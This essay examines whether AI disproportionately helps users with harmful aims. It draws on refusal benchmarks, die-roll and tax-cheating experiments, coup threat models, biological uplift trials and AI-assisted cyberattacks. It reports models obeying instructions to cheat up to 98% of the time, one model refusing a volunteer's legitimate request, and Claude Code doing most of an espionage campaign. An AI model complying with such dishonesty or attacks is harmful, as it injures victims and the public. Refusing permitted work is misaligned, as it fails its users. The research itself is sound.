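AI that helps with every goal equally well can still benefit dishonest users more, because they have more trouble getting help from other people. A baker can easily hire a bookkeeper, while a money launderer has trouble finding one who will keep quiet, so an AI bookkeeper that works for both is worth more to the launderer. AI therefore has a levelling effect between users with different intentions, since it gives dishonest people help that honest people could already get.

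### Refusals, bans and open-weight models

When Toyama published his theory in 2011, a computer ran whatever its user told it to run, but AI models often don't do what their users ask. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026).

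In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) measured how closely models' refusals depend on the user's aim. They gave 24 models, half American and half Chinese, 576 requests for help with gaining power or taking it away. Another 192 requests shifted no power but involved other things that models tend to refuse. The requests about power named no method, so a model could not refuse because of the method.

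| What the user wanted | Average share refused |
|---|---|
| To gain power without taking it from anyone | 3.1% |
| To make someone else lose power | 14.5% |
| To take power from someone else | 23.6% |
| – from an individual | 13.8% |
| – from a whole society | 41.3% |
| Something unrelated to power that models tend to refuse | 20.3% |

All 24 models that Martorell and colleagues tested refused requests to take power from others more often than requests to simply gain it, so AI does not help equally with every goal. But the models helped with more than half of the requests to take power from a whole society. One model refused 1% of the requests about power, while another refused 35%. Some of this help was harmless, since taking power can mean winning a promotion at the boss's expense. Refusal rates may also differ in ordinary use, because the researchers switched off the models' reasoning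 and sent only one message per conversation.

Refusals also stop people with good aims. *Blind Refusal* (2026) collects cases where a model would not help someone get around a rule that had lost its moral authority. In one case, a volunteer left water in the desert so that refugees would not die of thirst. A new law treated this as aiding illegal entry. The volunteer asked for help hiding the truck's location, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini refused. A people smuggler might have made the same request in similar words.

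Helping with a harmful project is a harder mistake to avoid, because much of the work involved looks ordinary. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that spread criticism of the United States through invented personas. They used ChatGPT to write posts, format data for worksheets and polish work reports. A model that refused all such formatting and editing would be much less useful to legitimate users. Harmful users also do not depend on a single company. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that they may use different models at different stages of an operation, along with older tools such as websites and social media accounts.

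Some of those models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the numbers that make up the model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. The developer cannot monitor how people use it or ban anyone. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, so a refusal by a leading provider may only delay a user in getting help. Safeguards are also imperfect where they exist. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month lapse at one provider.

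The premise that AI amplifies the intentions users already have holds only in a weaker form. AI systems give users with harmful aims less help when the aim is obvious, but about as much help as they give anyone else when the task looks innocent.

### Cheating through a machine

Archon Fung disputed the second premise, arguing that tools can shape their users' motives. A series of experiments now supports a version of his objection for small acts of dishonesty.

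Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked 597 Americans to report ten rolls of a die and paid them the reported number in cents for each roll. The true rolls added up to 35, so reporting a six every time earned 25 cents more than reporting honestly. The researchers randomly assigned people to report the rolls themselves or have a simple computer program do it, and also randomly assigned how they instructed the program.

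| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Entered each result | 95% |
| A program with fixed rules | Chose the number to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| A program trained on examples | Picked honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest examples | about 50% |
| A program with a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

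More people asked for a lie the less exactly they had to spell it out. Köbis and colleagues think that a vague instruction lets people profit from cheating without seeing themselves as cheats. A second study of 801 people had almost identical results, although participants could choose whether to use the program, and about half did.

The figure for the dial probably exaggerates the change. Only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have been counted as honest about 14% of the time. The results were similar when the researchers relabelled the dial and when they measured the inflation in reported rolls, but careless choices would have inflated the rolls too. The comparison with fixed rules doesn't have this problem, since people had to enter each false number on purpose. In that comparison, 25% of those using fixed rules still cheated, compared with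 5% of those who reported for themselves.

How people gave instructions changed what they chose to do, so the premise that users already have their intentions is wrong if intention means a settled plan. Toyama could reply that nearly everyone wants both a few extra cents and to feel honest, and that the program only changed which wish people acted on. That is a fair reading of the results, but it means that knowing people's motives in advance is not enough to predict which one a tool will strengthen, as Pedro Ferreira complained on Toyama's blog.

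These programs were much simpler than a chatbot. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary English, once for a human agent and once for an AI model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people did not ask the AI for detectably more cheating than they asked of the human. Ordinary language seems to work more like the fixed rules than the dial, presumably because people still have to put a request to cheat into words.

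When people asked their agents to cheat as much as possible, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed 98% of the time, and the open-weight Llama 3.3 obeyed 79%. Many human agents reported the true rolls instead, even though they earned more by obeying.

Köbis and colleagues repeated the comparison with a task closer to real life. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, and 35% of what they declared went to the Red Cross as a tax. Here participants did ask AI to cheat slightly more than human agents, telling it to declare 82.9% of their income on average, compared with 85.0% for human agents. Across the two tasks, human agents obeyed roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, while the AI models obeyed about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die-roll task.

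A reminder about fairness reduced the models' cheating only a little, except with GPT-4. The most reliable remedy was a flat ban on misreporting the die rolls, added to the end of each user's instructions. A provider can't write a separate ban for every way of cheating, so this approach would be hard to use widely.

Those models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones do not all behave alike. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) tested seven recent models as agents working in teams. When the agent's peer said nothing, 0% of Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 agents cheated, compared with 100% of Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol agents. The study did not test whether agents would obey a dishonest user, but its results suggest that whether an agent cheats depends heavily on how its developer trains the model.

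If models differ and people can choose between them, users' intentions will also affect which models they use. In a further experiment by Köbis and colleagues, people who picked an agent after seeing its past reports preferred dishonest ones, and they were more likely to pick a fully dishonest agent if it was a machine. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) includes this kind of choice in a mathematical model, in which the mix of AI agents in use depends on which ones people adopt. A developer that makes its model more honest may therefore lose the customers whose behaviour it most wanted to change.

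Delegation can also make people behave better. In a collective-risk game, group members each decide how much to pay into a common fund, and everyone may lose their money if the fund falls short. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that people acted more generously when an artificial agent played for them. This is probably because choosing an agent commits them to a plan in advance, whereas a player who decides round by round can always leave the next payment to others.

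None of this shows that AI gives people serious criminal aims. Someone who will let a program lie for 25 cents may be far from willing to rob a pensioner. The experiments concern the much larger number of people who are mostly honest but might cheat if it felt less like cheating. Because the premise fails for these people, AI could increase petty fraud even if no more of them set out to commit it.

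### Doing without accomplices

Many crimes take several people, and any of them may refuse or go to the police. The human agents who would not misreport a die roll are a very minor example of such refusal. Suppose a scheme needs three helpers who decide independently. If each obeys 40% of the time, the upper end of the range for people in the experiments, all three go along 6% of the time. If each obeys 60% of the time, as the AI models did in the tax task, all three go along 22% of the time. At the models' 95% rate in the die-roll task, this rises to 86%.

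Real criminals do better than this with human helpers, because they choose people they trust and can offer them a share of the proceeds. Delegating to a machine may also leave more evidence than delegating to a person, as Köbis and colleagues point out, and the AI provider may see that evidence. Anthropic reports in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that it stopped every operation described there and, where appropriate, shared intelligence with the authorities. Criminals who run an open-weight model on their own computer avoid the risk of detection by a provider.

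*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, applied the argument to seizures of power. In episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025), Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought Institute, explained that an elected leader who wants to rule without limits needs officials to carry out policies and soldiers to enforce them. Many of these people have ethical standards, so the leader has to offer a justification they can accept and avoid the most blatant steps. Even after a successful coup, the rest of society can make a country ungovernable. Davidson gives the example of Ghana, where he says a military government was so unpopular that it eventually handed back power.

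Advanced AI could do officials' work with fewer moral objections. In the extreme case, robots would replace soldiers, and Davidson thinks current American law might allow a government to program them to obey the president alone. He also worries that leaders could keep the best AI for themselves and use it to outmanoeuvre courts and opponents. He considers this a bigger danger than a classic military coup, which is very rare in mature democracies. By contrast, elected leaders have dismantled checks on their power more recently, as in Venezuela.

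One reply is that plotters need less help than the argument assumes. Davidson himself says that a tenth of an army can be enough for a coup. Soldiers mostly want to avoid fighting one another and to end up on the winning side, so a coup can succeed if the plotters make it look as though it already has and nobody contradicts them. If so, the check that AI removes is weaker than it first appears. But the same reasoning applies to an automated army, where a tenth secretly loyal to the plotters might be enough if the rest did nothing.

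Another reply is that AI systems could themselves refuse to help. In its published guidance for its model Claude, Anthropic notes that power grabs have always needed many people's cooperation. It wants Claude to see itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse, even when the request comes from Anthropic. The results of Martorell and colleagues suggest that models in general are far from reliable in this role. However, the models were more likely to refuse when the user was an AI agent, which could matter if agents come to do much of the work. A harder problem is that whoever trains a model decides what it refuses, so this reply offers the least protection against a government or company that trains its own.

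*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) argues that AI increases what a state can do but leaves its leader dependent on AI agents and the companies that provide them. Instead of a general who might refuse an order, the leader must rely on a provider who might cut off the service. This still limits the leader's power, but more narrowly, since a handful of executives are easier to pressure or replace than an army, and they may have ambitions of their own.

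Power could also become concentrated without anyone having to overcome other people's refusal to help. An interview with Hadshar by 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, describes a future where people keep voting for whoever offers them the most. They are content because AI is making them rich, while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment.

The premise that AI can replace people who might refuse to help is best supported for jobs done at a computer. AI can already replace a reluctant assistant there, and in experiments some models obey more readily than people do. The premise is still a forecast for coups, because no army can yet manage without human soldiers and the most important checks in a democracy have not been tested in this way.

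### How many harmful users there are, and how skilled

Providers publish figures on misuse, but none of the figures measures what share of use is harmful. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2025) reported banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025. Anthropic (2026) then reported 1.45 million bans for the second half, and its July 2026 update (Anthropic, 2026) reported 11.4 million for the first half of 2026, more than 16 times as many as a year earlier. But the company can also ban people for breaking its terms of service or for using Claude from a country where it isn't available. More sign-ups or better detection could also raise the number without any rise in harm.

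Revenue is a slightly better measure of scale. Customers who broke Anthropic's rules brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). This figure also measures rule-breaking rather than harm, so the harmful share is probably smaller.

OpenAI instead counts organised cases, and Nimmo (2025) reports that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* cites an OpenAI estimate that people use ChatGPT to spot scams up to three times as often as to run them. This is encouraging but hard to interpret, because one check usually protects one person, while a scammer can use one conversation to write a message that goes to thousands.

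For some harms, the share of users with harmful intentions hardly matters. A fraud wave takes many fraudsters, but a few people could carry out an attack that kills thousands if they had the skill. Research on how skilled offenders are has produced mixed findings.

Ordinary criminals tend to have less schooling than other people, and the link seems to be partly causal. Lance Lochner and Enrico Moretti (2004) used changes in American school-leaving laws to show that more schooling made people less likely to go to prison. The pattern is less consistent among terrorists. In *Engineers of Jihad* (2016), Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog examined violent Islamists who had grown up in Muslim countries. Among those who had been to university and whose subject was known, more than 40% had studied engineering, far more than expected by chance. Islamists who had grown up in the West were much less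 educated. Efraim Benmelech and Claude Berrebi (2007) found that Palestinian groups gave older and better-educated suicide bombers more important targets, and that these bombers killed more people.

These studies describe people who joined a group or got caught. A group with many volunteers can select the most able, so its members may be better educated than the people who would like to join. AI could make this difference matter, because people rejected by every group can still use a chatbot. The cases that AI providers publish are no more representative. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers suspected state groups, spyware companies, criminals and politically motivated individuals, but the company chose the most notable and novel cases, so capable users are probably overrepresented.

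The link between intention and skill matters more when AI amplifies existing skill than when it makes unskilled people capable. Suppose 1,000 people want to carry out a certain kind of attack, and each person capable of it does so once. If they are as skilled as the general population, 1% are capable, which means 10 attacks. If people with such aims are unusually unskilled, only 0.2% are capable, which means two attacks. A tool that lets each capable person carry out three attacks, but does nothing for the rest, raises these totals to 30 and six. A tool that instead makes one in 20 of the others capable raises them to about 60 and 52.

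| | Attacks if 1% are capable | Attacks if 0.2% are capable |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 10 | 2 |
| Tool that amplifies | 30 | 6 |
| Tool that levels | about 60 | about 52 |

Society has relied to some extent on the people who most want to do harm being bad at it. Their lack of skill prevents four fifths of the attacks when they have no tool or one that amplifies existing skill, since an amplifying tool needs a skilled user. It prevents only about an eighth when they have a tool that levels differences in skill.

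Evidence suggests that many organised groups use AI mainly to work faster. Nimmo wrote in October 2025 that they "bolt AI onto old playbooks" and do not gain new offensive abilities from OpenAI's models. But these groups already had some capacity, and more capable models have appeared since. The assumption that harmful users are numerous or skilled enough to matter is therefore reasonable for fraud and propaganda, where organised users already exist and AI makes them faster. For rare attacks that require expertise, whether the assumption holds depends on how much AI can help someone without it.

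## Biological misuse: what trials with novices and experts show

AI could make biological weapons more dangerous by letting more people do harm that experts can already do, or by letting experts do something worse. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, Sandbrink (2023) argued that language models mainly lower barriers, which others call raising the floor, because they make existing knowledge easier to find and use. Biological design tools learn from biological data to design new proteins or other biological agents, and he expected them mainly to raise the ceiling, meaning the worst harm that anyone could cause.

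AI narrows the gap in ability among people who mean harm when it helps the least skilled, and it amplifies existing ability when it extends what the most skilled can do. Both can happen together, since a language model can help less skilled people use a biological design tool.

Sandbrink's historical examples fall between novices and experts. The Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo failed to make biological weapons even though its lead scientist had a PhD in virology. Al-Qaeda's lead bioweapons scientist was a microbiologist who specialised in food production. Sandbrink thinks a chatbot might have helped both men with what they did not know. The people who gain most from AI may therefore be those with training in a neighbouring field.

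He also expected AI to affect what people try to do. If laboratory work looks easier, more groups may attempt it. Governments may also find biological weapons more attractive if AI makes their effects easier to predict. The United States left the biological weapons it developed in the 1960s out of its war plans, partly because they might have harmed its own troops. Archon Fung's point that motives depend on the available tools would apply to states too.

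### Separate thresholds for novices and experts

OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules that tie their safeguards to what a model can do, and both treat help for novices separately from help for experts. The table summarises OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Novice threshold | The model gives people with a basic technical background enough help to create a known biological or chemical threat | The model significantly helps people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
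| Company's response | Strong safeguards before release | Filters, access controls and protection against theft of the model |
| Expert threshold | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can do the whole job without people | The model can replace scarce specialists, so a well-funded team need not recruit one of the few hundred best in the world |
| Company's response | No further development until it has specified adequate safeguards | Protections at least as strong, covering more uses |

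OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European law, repeats those thresholds as the upper two of its three tiers. The lowest tier includes models that give experts only minor help.

According to its version history (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic added a threshold for help to moderately resourced state programmes in March 2025 and revised its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026. In April 2026, the novel-weapons threshold still covered any model that could "significantly help" an expert-backed team. Anthropic conceded at the time that, read literally, this already described many models, because they make people more productive in general. Under the new wording, a model crosses the threshold only if it replaces a specialist the team would otherwise need, so it could amplify an expert team's work a great deal without crossing it.

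Anthropic and OpenAI have both treated some models as if they had crossed the novice threshold, without being sure that they had. Anthropic added protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training. OpenAI did the same for ChatGPT Agent, according to NTI's *Risky Business*. OpenAI had written in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected its models to reach this level soon, but that access to laboratories and sensitive materials was still an obstacle.

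### Novices in a laboratory

Researchers test whether AI helps novices by measuring uplift, which is how much better people do with AI than with other available resources, such as the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published laboratory trial of this kind, run by the research organisation Active Site. The trial recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that together stood in for making a virus.

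The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone received safety training and had a fully equipped laboratory, but their only instructions for each task were its goal. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

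| | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Forecast by experts and experienced forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, one of the core tasks | 68.8% | 55.3% |

AI did not detectably improve the chance of completing the core workflow, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a benefit. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

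They then combined the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The low end would mean that AI made success less likely, but they estimated about an 86% chance that it helped at least somewhat. People with AI also got further through the tasks. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group was ahead on 21 of those steps. Among people who succeeded at growing cells, those with AI did so about six days sooner.

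The trial found no sign that experience or reasoning ability changed the effect of AI. Hong and colleagues could test this only for the task of growing cells, because too few people succeeded at the later tasks. People with higher reasoning scores did better in both groups. The same increase in score multiplied the odds of success by 1.95 without AI and by 1.84 with it. If AI had greatly narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker reasoners, reasoning scores should have mattered much less in the AI group. But both estimates are imprecise, and finding a difference between subgroups takes many more people than finding an average effect. Everyone in the trial was close to a beginner, so it could not show what experts would gain.

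Participants used AI actively, sending an average of 23 messages a day, but both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos can show manual techniques. Between the second and eighth weeks, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced that it did.

Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can use AI's advice better than novices can, because experts can spot mistakes and know what to ask next. This is the difference between the good and the poor judge in the advice model. The trial included no experts, so it could not test this suggestion, but the AI group's conversation records show how much bad advice the novices received.

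### How much of the failure was bad advice?

Some people took the trial as evidence that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, practical know-how that is hard to learn from text. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, give another explanation in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis published in November 2026. They examined one of the core tasks in detail. Participants first had to choose the right materials from a list and the right method for combining them. Both choices can be made at a computer, so AI should have been good at them.

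The original study counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, and 12 of them (21%) succeeded. Many of the 56 had also requested several wrong materials, and laboratory notebooks showed that they often used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 33 people used the right materials in their last attempt, and 29 of them also used the right method. The 12 who succeeded were 41% of the 29 who could have, so fewer people failed at the practical work than the original count suggested.

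If better advice had led all 60 people who requested materials to make the right choices, and 41% of them had then succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. The real number would probably be lower, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at the practical work. These successes would also be on only one task, and completing the workflow required two others.

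Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written prompts better than the 2025 models did. If newer models take less skill to use, they should especially help less skilled users, as the support assistants did by suggesting replies without being asked. The researchers expect that a new trial could find more uplift, but better advice in old conversations doesn't show that novices would succeed with it in a laboratory.

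Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, had already argued that safety assessments rely too heavily on the need for tacit knowledge as a barrier to misuse. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. The case shows that a determined person can sometimes do such work without expert supervision, but not how many others tried and failed. Skill with explosives may also be a poor guide to skill with viruses.

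### Novices at a computer

Novices gain much more when the whole task is on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested this with 57 people who had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. SecureBio and the AI company Scale AI collaborated on the study. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered difficult biology questions, alternating between tasks with and without AI. The other 47, who had technical training and could program, mostly did one longer task each, with or without AI. Participants could use several models from 2025 and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

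Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, or roughly three and a half times as high. The study reports that they were 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. The effect is large, and the low end of the plausible range for the odds ratio is 2.63. On a test about human pathogens, scores rose from 10% to 41%.

Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four tests where the researchers had expert scores. On the pathogen test, the experts scored 31%. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, and novices could take longer. No experts used AI, so the study cannot show whether AI would narrow the gap between novices and experts if both had it.

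The AI often did better alone than with a novice using it. On a molecular biology test, it scored 49% alone, while novices with AI scored 25% and experts 33%. Novices who deferred more to the AI tended to do better. In terms of the advice model, novices on this test seem to have scored much lower because they ignored good advice. In the Active Site trial, novices instead lost time by following bad advice. Which mistake hurts performance more depends on how reliable the AI is at the task.

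On one long virology task, however, novices scored 53% with AI and 58% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had given everyone the main scientific paper on the topic, so AI couldn't help by finding it. How much AI helps therefore depends on what the control group already has, as it did in the Indian school trials.

Safeguards made little apparent difference. About 90% of participants with AI gave no sign of having trouble getting past them.

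### What happens when the users are trained

In January 2024, OpenAI published a trial of GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had PhDs and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. They answered questions about how to create a biological threat, some with the internet alone and some with GPT-4 as well. On a ten-point scale, access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. It raised the completeness of the experts' answers by 0.82 points and the students' by 0.41.

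None of those gains was statistically significant, although the pattern looks like amplification. Some of the experts also had a research version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, which may explain part of their larger gain. GPT-4 is now so old that the trial is mainly useful as an example of how to compare novices and experts.

Few developers followed it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compared seven AI companies and listed a biological trial with human participants for only one, Anthropic. In that trial, groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with either the internet alone or a version of Claude without safeguards. Zhang and colleagues describe the uplift as notable and say it contributed to the stricter protections on Claude Opus 4. But Anthropic did not run the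 same test with experts.

Anthropic's trials in 2026 used people with much more training. It described several of them in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report on safety tests it published with the model in April. Biologists with PhDs but no background in weapons had 16 hours to write a complete plan for a difficult virology procedure. Graders checked each plan for 18 critical mistakes, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

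| Who wrote the plan | Number of plans | Average critical mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone, as an agent | 5 | 4.0 |

Biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better plans than a control group of six who had only the internet, averaging 4.3 mistakes instead of 6.6. But even the best plan had two critical mistakes, so none would have worked. With fewer mistakes left to fix, the next improvement may produce a plan that works. The agent did about as well without a biologist as the biologists did with the model, which suggests that their training added little to what the agent could do alone.

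Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists, including virologists and people with experience in weapons defence, to work with the model on plans for a catastrophic attack. The specialists generally produced plans they considered largely feasible. In a separate trial, ten biologists with PhDs but no weapons expertise attempted a similar task, and graders found serious gaps in even their best plans. Anthropic concluded that the model was a "force-multiplier of existing capabilities".

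This is weaker evidence of amplification than it seems, because the specialists might have produced feasible plans without the model. Anthropic itself says that experts can already find credible ways to cause such harm. The specialists' better plans show that they had more capacity, but not that AI added more to it. The typical specialist said the model saved meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. Several thought it helped most where the user knew least, which would narrow the differences between users. One warned, however, that people may simply be worse at noticing the model's mistakes outside their own field.

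The results of tests of Claude Mythos 5, in June 2026, were just as mixed. Anthropic reported that in chemistry, the model could do more for users who had more expertise and were better at drawing out its abilities. In biology, the company ran an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with someone skilled at using AI, worked on protecting a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Three were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams.

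Anthropic took this to suggest that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. With only six teams, though, the result could easily be luck. If the two kinds of team were equally good, generalists would take the top two places one time in five. No team worked without AI, so nobody knows how far ahead the specialists would have been without it. The exercise fits Sandbrink's examples, in which trained people failed for lack of knowledge just outside their field. All six biologists had PhDs, so even if the result holds, it would mean that AI evens out differences among trained people, and we could infer little from it about beginners.

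Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed its expert threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It thought the model could probably speed up a well-funded expert team and materially improve its chances. The model was still poor at coming up with new ideas and recovering from serious mistakes. Because of its concerns, Anthropic restricted advanced biology in the general-release version and offered fuller access only to vetted users.

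The conclusion was the same for a later version, Mythos 5.1. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment from September 2026, agrees that the model is probably below the expert threshold. But it notes that this judgement may rest on the opinions of fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed help with chemical weapons. It also criticises Anthropic for not asking an independent organisation to check the result before release.

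### Who accounts for most of the added risk?

The earlier threshold count used invented chances of success. The trials give some idea of how AI might change those chances, and so of whether novices or trained people would account for most of the added risk.

The table uses the Active Site estimate of 1.42 for trained people and experts in all three cases, because no comparable laboratory result exists for them. For novices, the first case uses the same estimate, the second uses the top of its plausible range, and the third assumes a much stronger AI that makes an additional 1% of novices capable of success.

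| Group | Successes without AI | Extra if all chances rise 1.42 times | Extra if novices' chances rise 2.62 times | Extra if 1% more novices succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 novices | 1 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 100 |
| 1,000 trained people | 10 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 10 experts | 5 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Novices' share of the extra successes | – | 6% | 20% | 94% |

With the uplift seen in mid-2025, trained people account for most of the added successes in this example, because they start with a much better chance and the same multiplier therefore adds more. For novices to add as many successes as trained people, AI would have to multiply their chances by about 5.2, twice the top of the plausible range. The multiplier could be higher for a whole project than for one task, since gains at several steps compound, but they compound for trained people too.

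The last column is different because the AI does enough of the work to make some novices capable who would otherwise have had almost no chance, and a very small share of novices is enough to make this difference. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes the related criticism that the company's novice threshold leaves unclear whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. In this example, enabling another 0.01% adds one success, fewer than the trained people add, while enabling another 1% adds 100.

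The Active Site result is therefore compatible with a low risk from novices in 2025 and a much higher one later. Its 5% to 7% success rate doesn't estimate a real novice's chances, because participants had a ready-made laboratory, did not have to obtain materials secretly, and worked on separate tasks instead of one continuous project. A similar trial with trained people would be the most useful new evidence. If AI tripled their chances instead of raising them by 42%, it would add 20 successes, and it would have to multiply novices' chances by 21 to add as many.

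The count also assumes that people in every group are equally likely to attempt an attack. The few cases that have become public suggest that trained people are more likely to try. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*, a threat report from Anthropic describes scientific researchers who used its models for such work. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* presents their intent as less certain. It quotes Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before its release and considered the cases state-sponsored. A state can recruit and equip scientists, so it has less need of an AI that helps beginners. But the cases a provider publishes are not a representative sample of the people who are trying.

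Successful attacks also differ in how much harm they do. If a new pathogen designed by experts killed 100 times as many people as a known one, one attack with it would do as much harm as all 100 extra novice attacks in the table. Sandbrink considered terrorism with a designed pathogen unlikely, because few people want to do it and the design would take considerable skill, time and money. He also expected language models to reduce those obstacles, so the help they give less skilled people could eventually allow more of them to use designed pathogens.

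## Cybercrime and espionage: who has gained so far

Cyberattacks are common enough to leave a record of how people have used AI in them, whereas the evidence on biological misuse comes mostly from trials because few people have attempted it. AI developers and security companies have published cases involving users who range from a careless petty criminal to national intelligence services.

AI can give an attacker more skill, speed or targets. Suppose an unskilled attacker breaks into 2% of targets and a skilled one into 20%, and each has time to try 50 a month. The unskilled attacker gets one victim and the skilled one gets 10. If AI lets both try 500, they get 10 and 100, so the gap grows tenfold but the ratio stays the same. If AI instead raises the unskilled attacker's success rate to 10%, they get five and 10. Extra speed has the same effect as extra targets when time is the limit, so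 only a gain in skill brings the unskilled attacker closer to the skilled one.

### Many easy victims

The clearest case of an unskilled attacker comes from AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business. Its *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal, or perhaps a very small group, who got into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. A firewall controls what traffic can enter an organisation's network. These were open to the internet and had weak passwords with no second login check. The attacker then stole complete databases of login details from several organisations and tried to reach their backups, possibly to prepare for ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

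The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to write software, plan attacks and suggest what to do next. AWS thinks that work on this scale would once have taken a larger and more skilled team. But the attacker's notes record repeated failures against anything except the easiest targets. When a system was up to date or did not match the plan, the attacker could not adapt and moved on to another target.

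AI therefore gave this person some skill, since they could not have written all that software alone, but not enough to break into well-defended systems. It helped more by increasing the number of systems they could target, and an attacker who can break into only poorly defended systems does far more damage by trying many of them.

An earlier case involved fewer victims and larger sums. The Japan Times (2025) reports that a hacker used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand between $75,000 and $500,000 in cryptocurrency. The victims included health-care providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), which disclosed the case, also describes a case of "no-code malware", in which someone sold ransomware written by AI. Criminals with no technical skill could already rent ransomware,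 so AI probably helped the seller more than the buyers.

### What state-linked groups gained

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of break-ins.

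The company estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to 10 minutes. Some security experts doubt the estimate, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*.

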